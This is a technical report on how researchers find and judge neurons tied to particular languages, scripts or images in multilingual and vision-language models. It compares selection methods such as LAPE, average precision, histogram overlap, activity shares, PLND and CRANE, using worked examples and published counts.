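# Neurons That Mix Languages, Scripts and Modalities in Multilingual and Multimodal Models

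## Neurons, features and the ways a unit can be shared

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with one shared set of learned numbers, called weights. A vision-language model extends the same kind of network to images, so that a photograph and a question about it pass through the same layers. Any parts of such a network that specialize in French, Japanese writing or pictures usually develop during training rather than by design, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

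Much of that search concerns neurons, the small computing units that make up a large part of each layer. A neuron might be active only on French text, respond to one meaning in any language, or respond to a mix of unrelated things. Engineers need to know which parts of a model the languages share if they want to stop it from replying in the wrong language, or to check that a safeguard built in English also holds in Thai.

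### Inside a feed-forward block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. In this report, neurons are the units of the hidden layer inside the feed-forward block. LLaMA-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, has about 352,000 of them.

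In the plain design, a neuron works in three steps. It first multiplies the token's vector $x$ entry by entry with its own list of input weights, $w_{in}$, and sums the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when $x$ points in much the same direction as the weights and negative when the two point opposite ways. An activation function then reshapes the sum. The simplest common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Finally, the neuron multiplies a list of output weights, $w_{out}$, by the result, and the block adds this scaled vector to the residual stream:

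$$\text{added vector} = \max(0,\ w_{in}\cdot x)\; w_{out}$$

The number in front of $w_{out}$ is the neuron's activation for that token. If the input weights match some trace of French in $x$ and the output weights point toward French words, the neuron makes a French continuation more likely when the text so far is French.

Most recent open models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020) proposed for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value and the other produces a second value, and the neuron multiplies them:

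$$\text{added vector} = \text{Swish}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{in}\cdot x)\; w_{out}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative numbers to nearly zero, but it lets small negative numbers through in weakened form. Llama models use Swish, while Google's Gemma models use a similar function called GELU. Because the gated block needs a third weight matrix, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the model the same size. The design caught on because it predicted text better, though Shazeer offered no theory of why.

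The product can be negative even when the gate is wide open. Swish turns a gate input of 3 into about 2.86. If the second value is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds its output vector. If the second value is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts that vector. With a gate input of −1, Swish returns about −0.27, so a second value of −2 yields a small positive activation of 0.54. *GLUScope*, a tool for browsing neurons (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), sorts a neuron's activations by the four combinations of signs of the gate input and the second value, because a researcher who looks only at the largest positive activations can miss most of what a gated neuron does.

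### What "active" means

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron as active on a token when its gate value exceeds zero, and many later studies of language neurons have followed it. This convention is simple and carries over from plain neurons, but it ignores the second value. A neuron with a gate input of 3 and a second value of 0 counts as active but adds nothing. If the second value is −2, the neuron still counts as active, but it pushes the model away from what its output weights represent. If those weights favour French words, the neuron makes French less likely.

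A yes-or-no count of activations also ignores the size of the gate value. A neuron whose gate input is near 0.5 on English and near 3 on French would be active on every token in both languages, so the count would show no difference between them. A neuron whose gate input is about −1 on English and −3 on everything else would never count as active, although its gate value still separates English from the rest. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a detection method that compares the full distribution of gate values in each language.

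Studies also differ in which number they call the activation in a gated block. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) uses the gate value, which is the output of the activation function. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), also about vision-language models, uses the product of the gate value and the second value, which is the number that scales the output weights. The two measures can rank the same neurons differently. The product also has no natural "on" threshold at zero, because it is positive when both values are negative as well as when both are positive.

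Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, go further and split each neuron in two, treating strong positive and strong negative activations as separate features. They do this because, when the activation is strong, the positive side responds to roughly the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors and the negative side to roughly their difference. Those two directions are close to perpendicular, so the two sides can respond to quite different content.

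### Images in the same neurons

A feed-forward block applies the same computation to every vector, whatever its source, and vision-language models use this to process images. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The results are called visual tokens. In the simplest designs there is one per patch, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels cut into patches of 14 by 14 gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens. These enter the sequence alongside the text tokens and pass through the same layers, so every neuron produces an activation for each visual token as well as each text token.

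Researchers can classify neurons by modality as well as by language. Xu and colleagues sort the neurons of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, by whether their strongest activations fall on visual tokens, text tokens or both. Visual tokens are harder to label than words because someone has to judge what each image patch shows, and the encoder has usually mixed information from the rest of the image into the token.

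### Five patterns of response

The idea "small" is *small* in English and *petit* in French. Five imaginary neurons are all active on the French phrase *un petit jardin* ("a small garden"), each for a different reason. The table shows how each behaves on other text; a dash means the neuron stays inactive.

| What the neuron responds to | *un petit jardin* | *a small garden* | *il pleut* (French, "it is raining") | *está lloviendo* (Spanish, "it is raining") | *the invoice is overdue* |
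|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only: French | active | – | active | – | – |
| Concept only: "small" | active | active | – | – | – |
| Concept in one language: "small" in French | active | – | – | – | – |
| Related languages: French, Spanish and their relatives | active | – | active | active | – |
| Unrelated things: "small" in French, and unpaid bills | active | – | – | – | active |

Researchers cannot tell these neurons apart using only the phrase about the garden. They also need to test the same meaning in other languages and other meanings in the same language, and even then they can test only a finite number of sentences. Without the sentence about the invoice, the neuron that responds to unrelated things would look exactly like the neuron for "small" in French.

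A neuron that responds to "small" in any language is a shared neuron. One that responds to "small" mainly in French is a concept-and-language neuron. It is easy to mistake for a general French neuron because both are active mainly on French text, but the concept-and-language neuron is inactive on most French sentences. Simple counts per language obscure this difference.

The common label "language-specific neuron" adds some confusion because it often covers language families as well as single languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that, under the selection rule of Tang and colleagues, a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them.

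The same five patterns apply to modality, the kind of input. A neuron that responds to both the word *doughnut* and image patches that show one corresponds to the neuron for "small" in any language. A neuron that responds to image patches regardless of what they depict corresponds to the general French neuron.

### Which neurons are polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Of the five neurons in the table, only the one for *petit* and unpaid bills clearly qualifies. The neuron for "small" responds to words that are spelled differently but share a meaning, and the French neuron responds to text on any topic as long as it is in French. The neuron for French and Spanish is a borderline case, because researchers could treat the Romance languages as one category or count each language separately.

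Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what a researcher counts as a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Their colleague Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one researcher will count as one concept and another as two. The cut-off for weak activations also matters. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to sea voyages in general and steam engines, so it looks much less specific when the weaker activations are counted.

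A neuron can also have a coherent effect on the output even when the inputs that activate it look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. Its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector, so a search through positive activations would have missed the connection.

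Polysemantic neurons are the main reason for a second kind of unit. Many researchers came to believe that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons at once, an idea they call superposition. Cammarata disputes that this explains the classic examples, but it has shaped the field's tools. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to recover such directions. It takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and learns to rewrite it as a sum:

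$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction on the current token. There are usually many more directions than entries in $x$, and training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few are active at a time. Each direction with its strength is an SAE feature. In the usual designs strengths are never negative, so features avoid the sign problem that gated neurons have. But a feature depends on how the autoencoder was trained, whereas a neuron is part of the model. Features can show all five patterns in the table, including the polysemantic one.

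### Decodable, selective, necessary

Three claims about a language and a model often run together, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that language is decodable. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a token comes from French text. If the probe succeeds, the information is there. But the probe is separate from the model, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies this gap as a main limitation of the method. The model may not use the information the probe finds. Information can be left over from earlier processing, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, and later layers may never use it. A successful probe also doesn't single out any neuron, since thousands of neurons could each respond only slightly more to French.

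A stronger claim is that a particular neuron is selective, meaning, for example, that it is more active on French than on other languages. Researchers measure this by counting activations, and it is usually why they call a neuron "language-specific". But a difference in activity doesn't show that the model needs the neuron, since later layers may not use its output, or other neurons may do the same work.

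The claim that French depends on the neuron is about function, so researchers have to interfere with the model to test it. *CRANE* (2026) defines language specificity by such a test, in which disturbing a set of neurons must hurt the target language disproportionately more than the others. A neuron may also be necessary for French without being selective for it, for example if it is equally active in every language. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, describes the same mismatch in both directions, since parts of a model can influence its answer even where a probe recovers little, and a probe can recover information that the model does not use.

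The standard test of whether a model needs a unit is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with a constant and measures what the model loses. If a neuron's gate value is normally near 2 in every language, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they rarely receive, and some of the damage may come from how unusual that input is. When testing a neuron's role in French, replacing its activation with the average over the other languages keeps it in the normal range and removes only what distinguishes French.

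Researchers usually measure the loss with negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each token of a real text, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 1/4 gives an NLL of about 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If an ablation raises the average NLL by about 0.69, perplexity doubles, whatever its starting value. On-target damage is the rise in loss on the language the ablation was aimed at, and off-target damage is the rise on the others. If an ablation harms French but spares English and Japanese, that is evidence that French depends on those neurons in particular, whereas equal damage to every language may only show that the neurons matter to the model in general.

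Steering changes a model's activations to change its output. A researcher might set a group of French neurons to the values they typically take on French text while the model answers an English question, then check whether the answer is in French. If it is, setting those neurons to those values is enough to push the output toward French. The model may still have other ways to produce French, and only removing the neurons can show whether it needs them.

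## How researchers assign a neuron to a language

To silence or steer a model's French neurons, researchers first need a rule for picking them out of several hundred thousand. Most rules compare a neuron's activity across languages, so they find neurons that are selective for particular languages. Others estimate how much each neuron affects the model's computation, which comes closer to testing whether the model depends on it. Both kinds of rule score each neuron on a sample of text and then apply a cut-off. Two rules applied to the same model can return mostly different neurons.

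### How often a neuron is active

The usual baseline is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which comes from Tang and colleagues. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model, in up to seven languages. For each neuron they recorded its activation probability $p_k$ in each language $k$, which is the share of tokens with a gate value above zero. They then divided these probabilities by their sum and computed the entropy of the result:

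$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde p_k \ln \tilde p_k$$

Entropy measures how evenly a total is spread. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and it reaches its maximum if the neuron is active equally often in all of them. With four languages the maximum is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats, the unit for entropies based on natural logarithms. Here are three imaginary neurons:

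| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | Spanish | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly French | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| French and Spanish | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Every language | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.39 |

The probabilities in the first row already add up to 1, so the division doesn't change them. The row's four terms are 0.150, 0.179, 0.150 and 0.230, which sum to 0.71. In the last row, each probability becomes 0.25 after the division, so the score is the maximum.

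Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. Entropy alone would select some neurons that hardly ever activate, because the division removes the overall activation rate. For example, a neuron with probabilities of 0.005, 0.08, 0.005 and 0.01 also scores 0.71. They therefore require an activation probability in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for LLaMA-2 70B.

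The minimum also determines the label, since a neuron belongs to every language in which its probability reaches that minimum. With a minimum of 0.515, the mostly French neuron could count as French, but the French and Spanish neuron would not count as either language because its highest probability is only 0.45. If all its probabilities doubled, its LAPE would still be 1.02, but it could count as both French and Spanish.

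Because the rule selects a fixed percentage of neurons with the lowest scores, it returns neurons from any model, and would do so even if a researcher shuffled the language labels of the texts. The list alone is therefore not evidence that a model has specialised neurons. Researchers have to look at the scores themselves or silence the neurons to show that.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a variant that subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from the entropy. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses it as a second baseline. With a multiplier of 0.341, the value for Llama-3.1-8B, the mostly French neuron scores 0.44 and its rarely active twin scores 0.68, so the variant ranks the more active neuron first.

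Tang and colleagues also tried other scores. One selects any neuron that is active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, even if it is just as active in other languages. Another computes the entropy from average gate values instead of probabilities. They then trained separate copies of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language and looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the rest. They preferred LAPE because silencing the neurons it selected caused damage that was most clearly concentrated on the intended language.

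### How well a neuron sorts texts

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Kojima, Okimura and colleagues treat each neuron as a crude language detector. They sampled 500 texts in each of six languages, half from a paraphrase dataset and half from a translation dataset, and averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in each text.

To find French neurons, they rank all 3,000 texts by this number and compute the neuron's average precision. For each French text, they calculate the fraction of texts from the top of the ranking through that text that are French, then average these fractions. For example, if two of six texts are French and they rank first and third, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A neuron scores 1 if every French text ranks above every other text, and about 0.17, the share of French texts in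 the sample, if its ranking is unrelated to language.

Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. A neuron whose output is lower on every French text than on any non-French text scores only about 0.09, yet it separates French from the rest as reliably as one that scores 1. The earlier method they adapted kept only the highest-scoring neurons. It also used a neuron's highest output in each text, which suits a search for neurons that respond to particular words. Kojima and colleagues use the average output instead, which favours neurons that stay active throughout a text.

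Average precision depends only on how a neuron's output ranks the texts. A neuron with an output of 1.1 on every French text and 1.0 on all others scores a perfect 1 for French, although the difference may be too small to affect the model's predictions. Selecting a fixed 2,000 neurons per language raises the same problem as LAPE's percentage, because the list is as long for the smallest model in the study as for the largest.

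The study also counts neurons differently, with a total of 1,359,872 in LLaMA-2 7B, nearly four times the number of hidden units in the model's feed-forward blocks. That total matches the combined number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward parts, so a "French neuron" in this study can be part of the attention mechanism.

### The whole range of gate values

Counting activations or ranking averages discards most of the information about what a neuron does. The distribution-aware method, published in September 2026, keeps the full range of gate values, including negative ones. It uses the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues but only 100,000 Wikipedia tokens from each.

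For each neuron, the method builds a histogram of gate values in each language. It then compares every pair of languages with the overlap coefficient, the area that the two histograms share:

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\ p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of gate value $v$ on text in language $k$. The coefficient is 1 if the neuron's gate values have the same distribution in both languages and 0 if the two distributions don't overlap.

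The next step divides the languages into two groups. Seven languages can be divided in 63 ways, and the method measures each division by the overlap between the two most similar languages on opposite sides. It chooses the division where this overlap is smallest, and selects the neuron if the overlap is below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 1% of the candidates pass. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 0.40.

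Researchers label the neuron by the smaller group. The neuron is single-language if that group contains one language and multi-language otherwise. The largest multi-language group in Llama-3.1-8B combines Chinese and Japanese.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* sorts the selected single-language neurons into four patterns. In the familiar pattern, the gate value is positive on the target language and negative on the others. In the reverse pattern, it is negative only on the target language. In the other two, it is positive in every language or negative in every language, but clearly different on the target. LAPE is suited only to the familiar pattern. This matters most for English, where about 70% of the English neurons that the new method finds in Llama-3.1-8B have a negative average gate value on English text.

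The researchers found almost the same neurons with anywhere from 50 to 800 histogram bins. Replacing the overlap coefficient with other measures that compare the shapes of two distributions also changed the selection little, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.92 to 0.99 between the old and new sets. A measure that also grows with the size of the gate values gave a Jaccard overlap of only 0.47, because it favoured neurons with widely varying values.

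The method also works on the product of the gate value and the second value, but LAPE does not work well on it. Gate values in Llama-3.1-8B are positive on about a quarter of tokens, and the rate differs between languages. The product is positive on about half the tokens in every language, so its sign carries almost no information about language.

The method selects neurons more reliably than it labels them. It divides the languages into two groups and assigns the neuron to the smaller one, which is reasonable when one language differs from six. But if the sample were French, Spanish, Italian, English and Japanese, a neuron active on the Romance languages and silent on the other two would be labeled "English and Japanese". A division into two groups also hides any third group, but only 50 of the 3,626 neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B had one.

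### A language's share of the activity

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, use a simpler comparison of sizes. They study English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and call each of these a domain. For each neuron they take the absolute value of the product of gate value and second value, and average it over about 49,000 tokens per domain. If $M_d$ is the average for domain $d$, the domain's share is

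$$\sigma_d = \frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'} M_{d'}}$$

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues call a neuron selective if one of its shares exceeds 0.60. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on Chinese and 0.5 on each of the other three domains has a share of 0.67 for Chinese, so it counts as selective.

The researchers first remove the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity over all four domains. Some of these neurons take very large values on any kind of text, and silencing them damages the model on all kinds of text. If they stayed in, a researcher could mistake this general damage for the loss of a particular language.

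A fixed cut-off, unlike a percentage, can select no neurons. When Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to four groups of school and university subjects instead of languages, none of the 939,008 neurons in their three models exceeded 0.60. This makes it less likely that the method will find specialists no matter which categories a researcher tests.

Their silencing experiments use a looser rule. For each domain, they silence the 2% of all neurons whose share for that domain is furthest above 0.25. The four sets barely overlap, so together they cover nearly 8% of a model's neurons. At most 1.14% of the model's neurons exceed 0.60, their own threshold for strong selectivity, so at least 85% of the silenced neurons do not meet it. The results of those experiments apply to all the silenced neurons, not just the strongly selective ones.

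Taking absolute values also discards the sign. A neuron that adds its output vector on Spanish text and subtracts it on English text can have equal shares in both, even though it has opposite effects on the model.

### How much a neuron changes the computation

Activity does not show whether a neuron does anything useful, so Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measure what happens without it. Their method is called parallel language-specific neuron detection, or PLND. For a neuron $N$ in layer $i$ and a text $c$, the importance is the size of the change in that layer's output:

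$$\text{Imp}(N\,|\,c) = \lVert T_i^{\setminus N}(h) - T_i(h) \rVert$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input when the model reads the text, $T_i(h)$ is its output, and $T_i^{\setminus N}$ is the same layer with the neuron's weights set to zero. A neuron is assigned to French if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every French text in the sample.

Removing several hundred thousand neurons one at a time would be very slow. In a feed-forward block there is a shortcut, because a neuron contributes exactly its activation times its output weights. Removing it takes away that vector and nothing else in the layer. For a single token, the importance is therefore

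$$\lvert \text{activation} \rvert \times \lVert w_{out} \rVert$$

where the activation is the product of gate value and second value. One ordinary run of the model supplies this number for all the neurons at once. PLND also covers the attention part, where any row or column of a weight matrix counts as a neuron and the importance is an approximation based on how much the attention pattern changes.

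Unlike LAPE, this measure gives a score of zero to a neuron whose second value is zero, no matter how large its gate value is. A neuron with small activations can still be important if its output weights are large.

PLND has a different weakness. It selects neurons without comparing languages, so a neuron that matters to every text in every language would be selected for all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this matters in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. Neurons selected for every language made up only 0.02% of the total. Silencing the selected neurons outside the attention part of the middle layers lowered scores on a mathematics test in languages other than English by 8.0 points, and the drop was still 7.6 points when they didn't silence the shared neurons. General-purpose neurons therefore explain little of that effect.

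Because a neuron must matter to *every* text, the list also depends on the sample size. An extra text can remove a neuron from the list but can never add one. To cover most of each language's vocabulary, Zhao and colleagues used 20,000 web texts each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian but 180,000 for English, so an English neuron had to matter to nine times as many texts.

A change in one layer's output may also disappear in later layers. *CRANE* instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each neuron's contribution to the model's final output. This method starts with the score the model gave its output and divides that score among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It repeats the division layer by layer back toward the input, keeping the total constant, so every neuron gets a relevance value for each text.

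The method then looks at how these values vary across the texts of one language. It uses kurtosis, where $R$ is the neuron's relevance, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. The method adjusts the values within each layer and looks for neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

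The reasoning is that a neuron needed for a language will have its relevance concentrated in that language. But kurtosis favours neurons that are highly relevant to a few of the language's texts, while a general neuron for that language should be relevant to nearly all of them. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 on one French text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half the French texts and 0 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value.

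*CRANE* treats the resulting list as a set of candidates and then tests it by silencing all of them together. Its measure of success, LangSpec-F1, combines two fractions. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the target language's test score, $\Delta_{other}$ the largest drop in any other language, and $S$ the target's original score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \Delta_{other}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta}{S}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

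When the researchers silenced the candidate Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test fell from 0.372 to 0.223. The largest drop in any other language was 0.106, in English. These drops give a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a combined score of 0.47, while neurons chosen by LAPE scored close to zero on the same kind of test. Silencing the whole set at once cannot show which neurons were responsible, and a set can score well even if many of its neurons contribute nothing.

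### One neuron, several verdicts

The four methods that compare activity can give completely different results for the same neuron. The table applies them to four imaginary neurons, using equal amounts of English, French, Japanese and Spanish text. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second value always has the same size, and in the first and last rows the gate value is constant when the neuron is active and zero otherwise.

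| Behaviour of the neuron | LAPE | Average precision | Largest overlap between the two groups | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on 80% of French tokens and 5–10% of others | 0.71: French | near 1: French | 0.30: French | 0.80: French |
| Active on 90% of tokens in every language, with gate values of 2 to 3 on French and 0.5 to 1.5 elsewhere | 1.39: rejected | near 1: French | 0.10: French | 0.45: below 0.60 |
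| Gate value near −0.27 on English and −0.14 elsewhere | never active: rejected | about 0.14, the minimum: English | near 0: English | 0.39: below 0.60 |
| Active on 3% of French tokens and 0.1% of others | 0.40, but too rarely active: rejected | depends on how many French texts activate it | 0.97: rejected | 0.91: French |

The verdicts for LAPE and average precision assume that these scores are extreme enough to make the list, since both methods use rankings.

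The second neuron is active equally often in every language, so LAPE gives it the highest possible entropy, even though its gate values on French rarely overlap with those on other languages. The last neuron might respond to a single French word or idea. Its share for French is very high because it is almost never active in other languages, but its gate value is zero on nearly all tokens in every language, so its histograms for French and the other languages look almost the same.

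Such disagreements are common in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution-aware method selected 2,972 single-language neurons and LAPE selected 4,587, with only 989 in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.15). PLND and *CRANE* could disagree with all four methods because their scores also depend on a neuron's output weights or on what later layers do with its output.

### The languages and texts in the sample

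Every method except PLND defines a language neuron by contrast with the other languages in the sample. Tang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since entropy across languages is meaningless for a model tested on only one. The choice of languages also affects the result. For example, a neuron with activation probabilities of 0.10 in English, 0.90 in French, 0.10 in Japanese and 0.90 in Spanish has a LAPE of 1.02 out of a possible 1.39. If the researcher leaves out Spanish, the score falls to 0.60 out of a possible 1.10, and the neuron appears specific to French.

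The share metric also depends on the number of languages. A neuron that is five times as active on French as on each other language has a French share of 0.63 in a comparison of four languages and 0.45 in a comparison of seven. A cut-off of 0.60 would assign it to French in the first comparison but not in the second, even though its activity is the same. Researchers comparing results should therefore rerun the methods on the same languages instead of comparing published lists.

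The amount of text a method uses limits which neurons it can judge. A neuron that activates once in 10,000 tokens of French will activate about 10,000 times in Tang and colleagues' sample, about ten times in the distribution-aware method's sample of 100,000 tokens, and about five times in Armstrong and colleagues' sample. This matters little for neurons that respond to French in general, but the small samples will give unreliable estimates for neurons that respond to particular French words. Samples with equal numbers of tokens can also contain different amounts of text, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others.

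Researchers can mistake the effect of a text's source for the effect of its language. Armstrong and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia, their code from short programming exercises, and their Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated texts, so they could misclassify a neuron that responds to encyclopedic style as an English neuron. Using Wikipedia for every language reduces this risk, although the articles still cover different topics in different languages. Kojima and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because their two datasets contain similar material in all six languages, but 500 short texts contain fewer rare words and unusual subjects.

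## How many neurons are tied to a language, and where they sit

Published counts of language-specific neurons tend to be near 1% of a model's feed-forward neurons, partly because some researchers chose that percentage before they looked at the model. The counts can show how the selected neurons divide among languages and layers, but that division also depends on the selection rule.

### Counts and their denominators

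In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among 2.29 million. Their rule keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, so it fixed this total in advance.

The rule doesn't fix how many neurons each language gets, because one neuron can belong to several languages. Tang and colleagues counted 6,154 neurons for Spanish, 6,106 for Indonesian, 6,082 for French, 5,216 for Japanese, 5,153 for Chinese and 4,980 for Vietnamese, but only 836 for English. These numbers add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. The six larger counts are close together even though the languages made up different shares of LLaMA-2's training data, such as 0.16% for French and 0.03% for Indonesian.

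The table compares counts from several selection rules. Only the last three rows use a rule that could have returned no neurons.

| Selection rule | Model | Units in total | Units selected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% of LAPE scores | LLaMA-2 70B | 2.29 million | about 23,000 | 1% |
| Lowest 1% of LAPE scores | Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 4,587 | 1% |
| 1,000 highest and 1,000 lowest average precisions | LLaMA-2 7B | 1,359,872, including attention | 2,000 per language | 0.15% per language |
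| Small overlap between histograms | Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 3,626 | 0.79% |
| Activity share above 0.60 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 250,880 | about 2,860 | 1.14% |
| Activity share above 0.60 | Llama-3.2-3B | 229,376 | about 1,490 | 0.65% |
| Activity share above 0.60 | Mistral-7B | 458,752 | about 3,850 | 0.84% |

The last three rows come from Armstrong and colleagues, who compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Their result is better evidence of specialisation than a fixed percentage, but it doesn't confirm the 1% figure. A cut-off of 0.50 or 0.70, or a longer list of languages, would have given a different share.

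Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages and repeated the selection with cut-offs from 1% to 5%. At 1%, Llama-3.1-8B had more Korean neurons than French ones (556 and 269), but at 5% it had fewer (1,484 and 1,786). Which language has more neurons can therefore depend on the cut-off.

The number of neurons assigned to a language also depends on which other languages are included. With seven languages, LAPE assigned 822 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to French and 715 to Chinese, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. With the 21 languages used by Gurgurov and colleagues, it assigned 269 to French and 681 to Chinese. The two studies used different texts, which may explain part of the change. But the longer list also includes Italian and Portuguese, so LAPE is less likely to select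 neurons that French shares with them. The only added language related to Chinese is Tibetan, and the relation is distant.

### Languages and school subjects

No neuron reached a 60% share for any of Armstrong and colleagues' four subject groups, which were quantitative reasoning, biomedical science, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For 99% of neurons, the largest share was 38.8% or less, while a neuron with no preference would have 25% for each group. Even without strongly selective neurons, a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' internal vectors with over 85% accuracy.

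Their explanation is that neurons specialise when parts of the training data use different tokens. Chinese and English texts have few tokens in common, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts neurons that English uses little. English questions about cells and about equations share most of their words, so training on either adjusts mostly the same neurons.

The measure may contribute to the contrast. Armstrong and colleagues average a neuron's activity over all tokens of a text, and nearly every token of a Chinese text is Chinese, while few words in a biology question are specific to biology. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on one technical term in a 30-word biology question and 0.1 on every other word of any subject. Its average is about 0.20 on biology and 0.10 on each of the other three groups, which gives a biology share of 0.40. That is well below 0.60, even though the neuron responds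 strongly only to biology. The result rules out neurons that are active throughout texts on one subject, but not neurons that respond to a subject's vocabulary. Armstrong and colleagues add that finer categories than their four might also reveal some structure.

### Early and late layers

Tang and colleagues found that the language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B are concentrated in its early and late layers. If a neuron is counted once for each of its languages, the second of the model's 80 layers has about 7,000, a fifth of the total. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. The numbers then rise, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,000. Kojima and colleagues studied models from three families and also found most language-specific neurons in the first and last few layers.

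Tang and colleagues explain the U-shaped distribution of language-specific neurons across layers by comparing translations of the same text. They averaged each text's token vectors at each layer and measured how similar the averages were across languages. Similarity rises quickly in the early layers, peaks, and falls towards the end, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. In their view, the early layers convert each language into a shared form, and the late layers convert the result back into the words of one language. Both conversions would need language-specific neurons, but the processing in between would not.

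Their appendix shows that BLOOM, a model that an international research collaboration trained on a more balanced mix of languages, is an exception, with almost no language-specific neurons in its early layers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, only 74 of the 6,070 assignments of a neuron to a language fall in the first 20 of 30 layers. Kojima and colleagues found language-specific neurons in both the early and late layers of smaller BLOOM models, but they also counted parts of the attention mechanism and neurons whose output is lowest on the target language. The concentration of these neurons in early layers may therefore depend partly on what researchers count.

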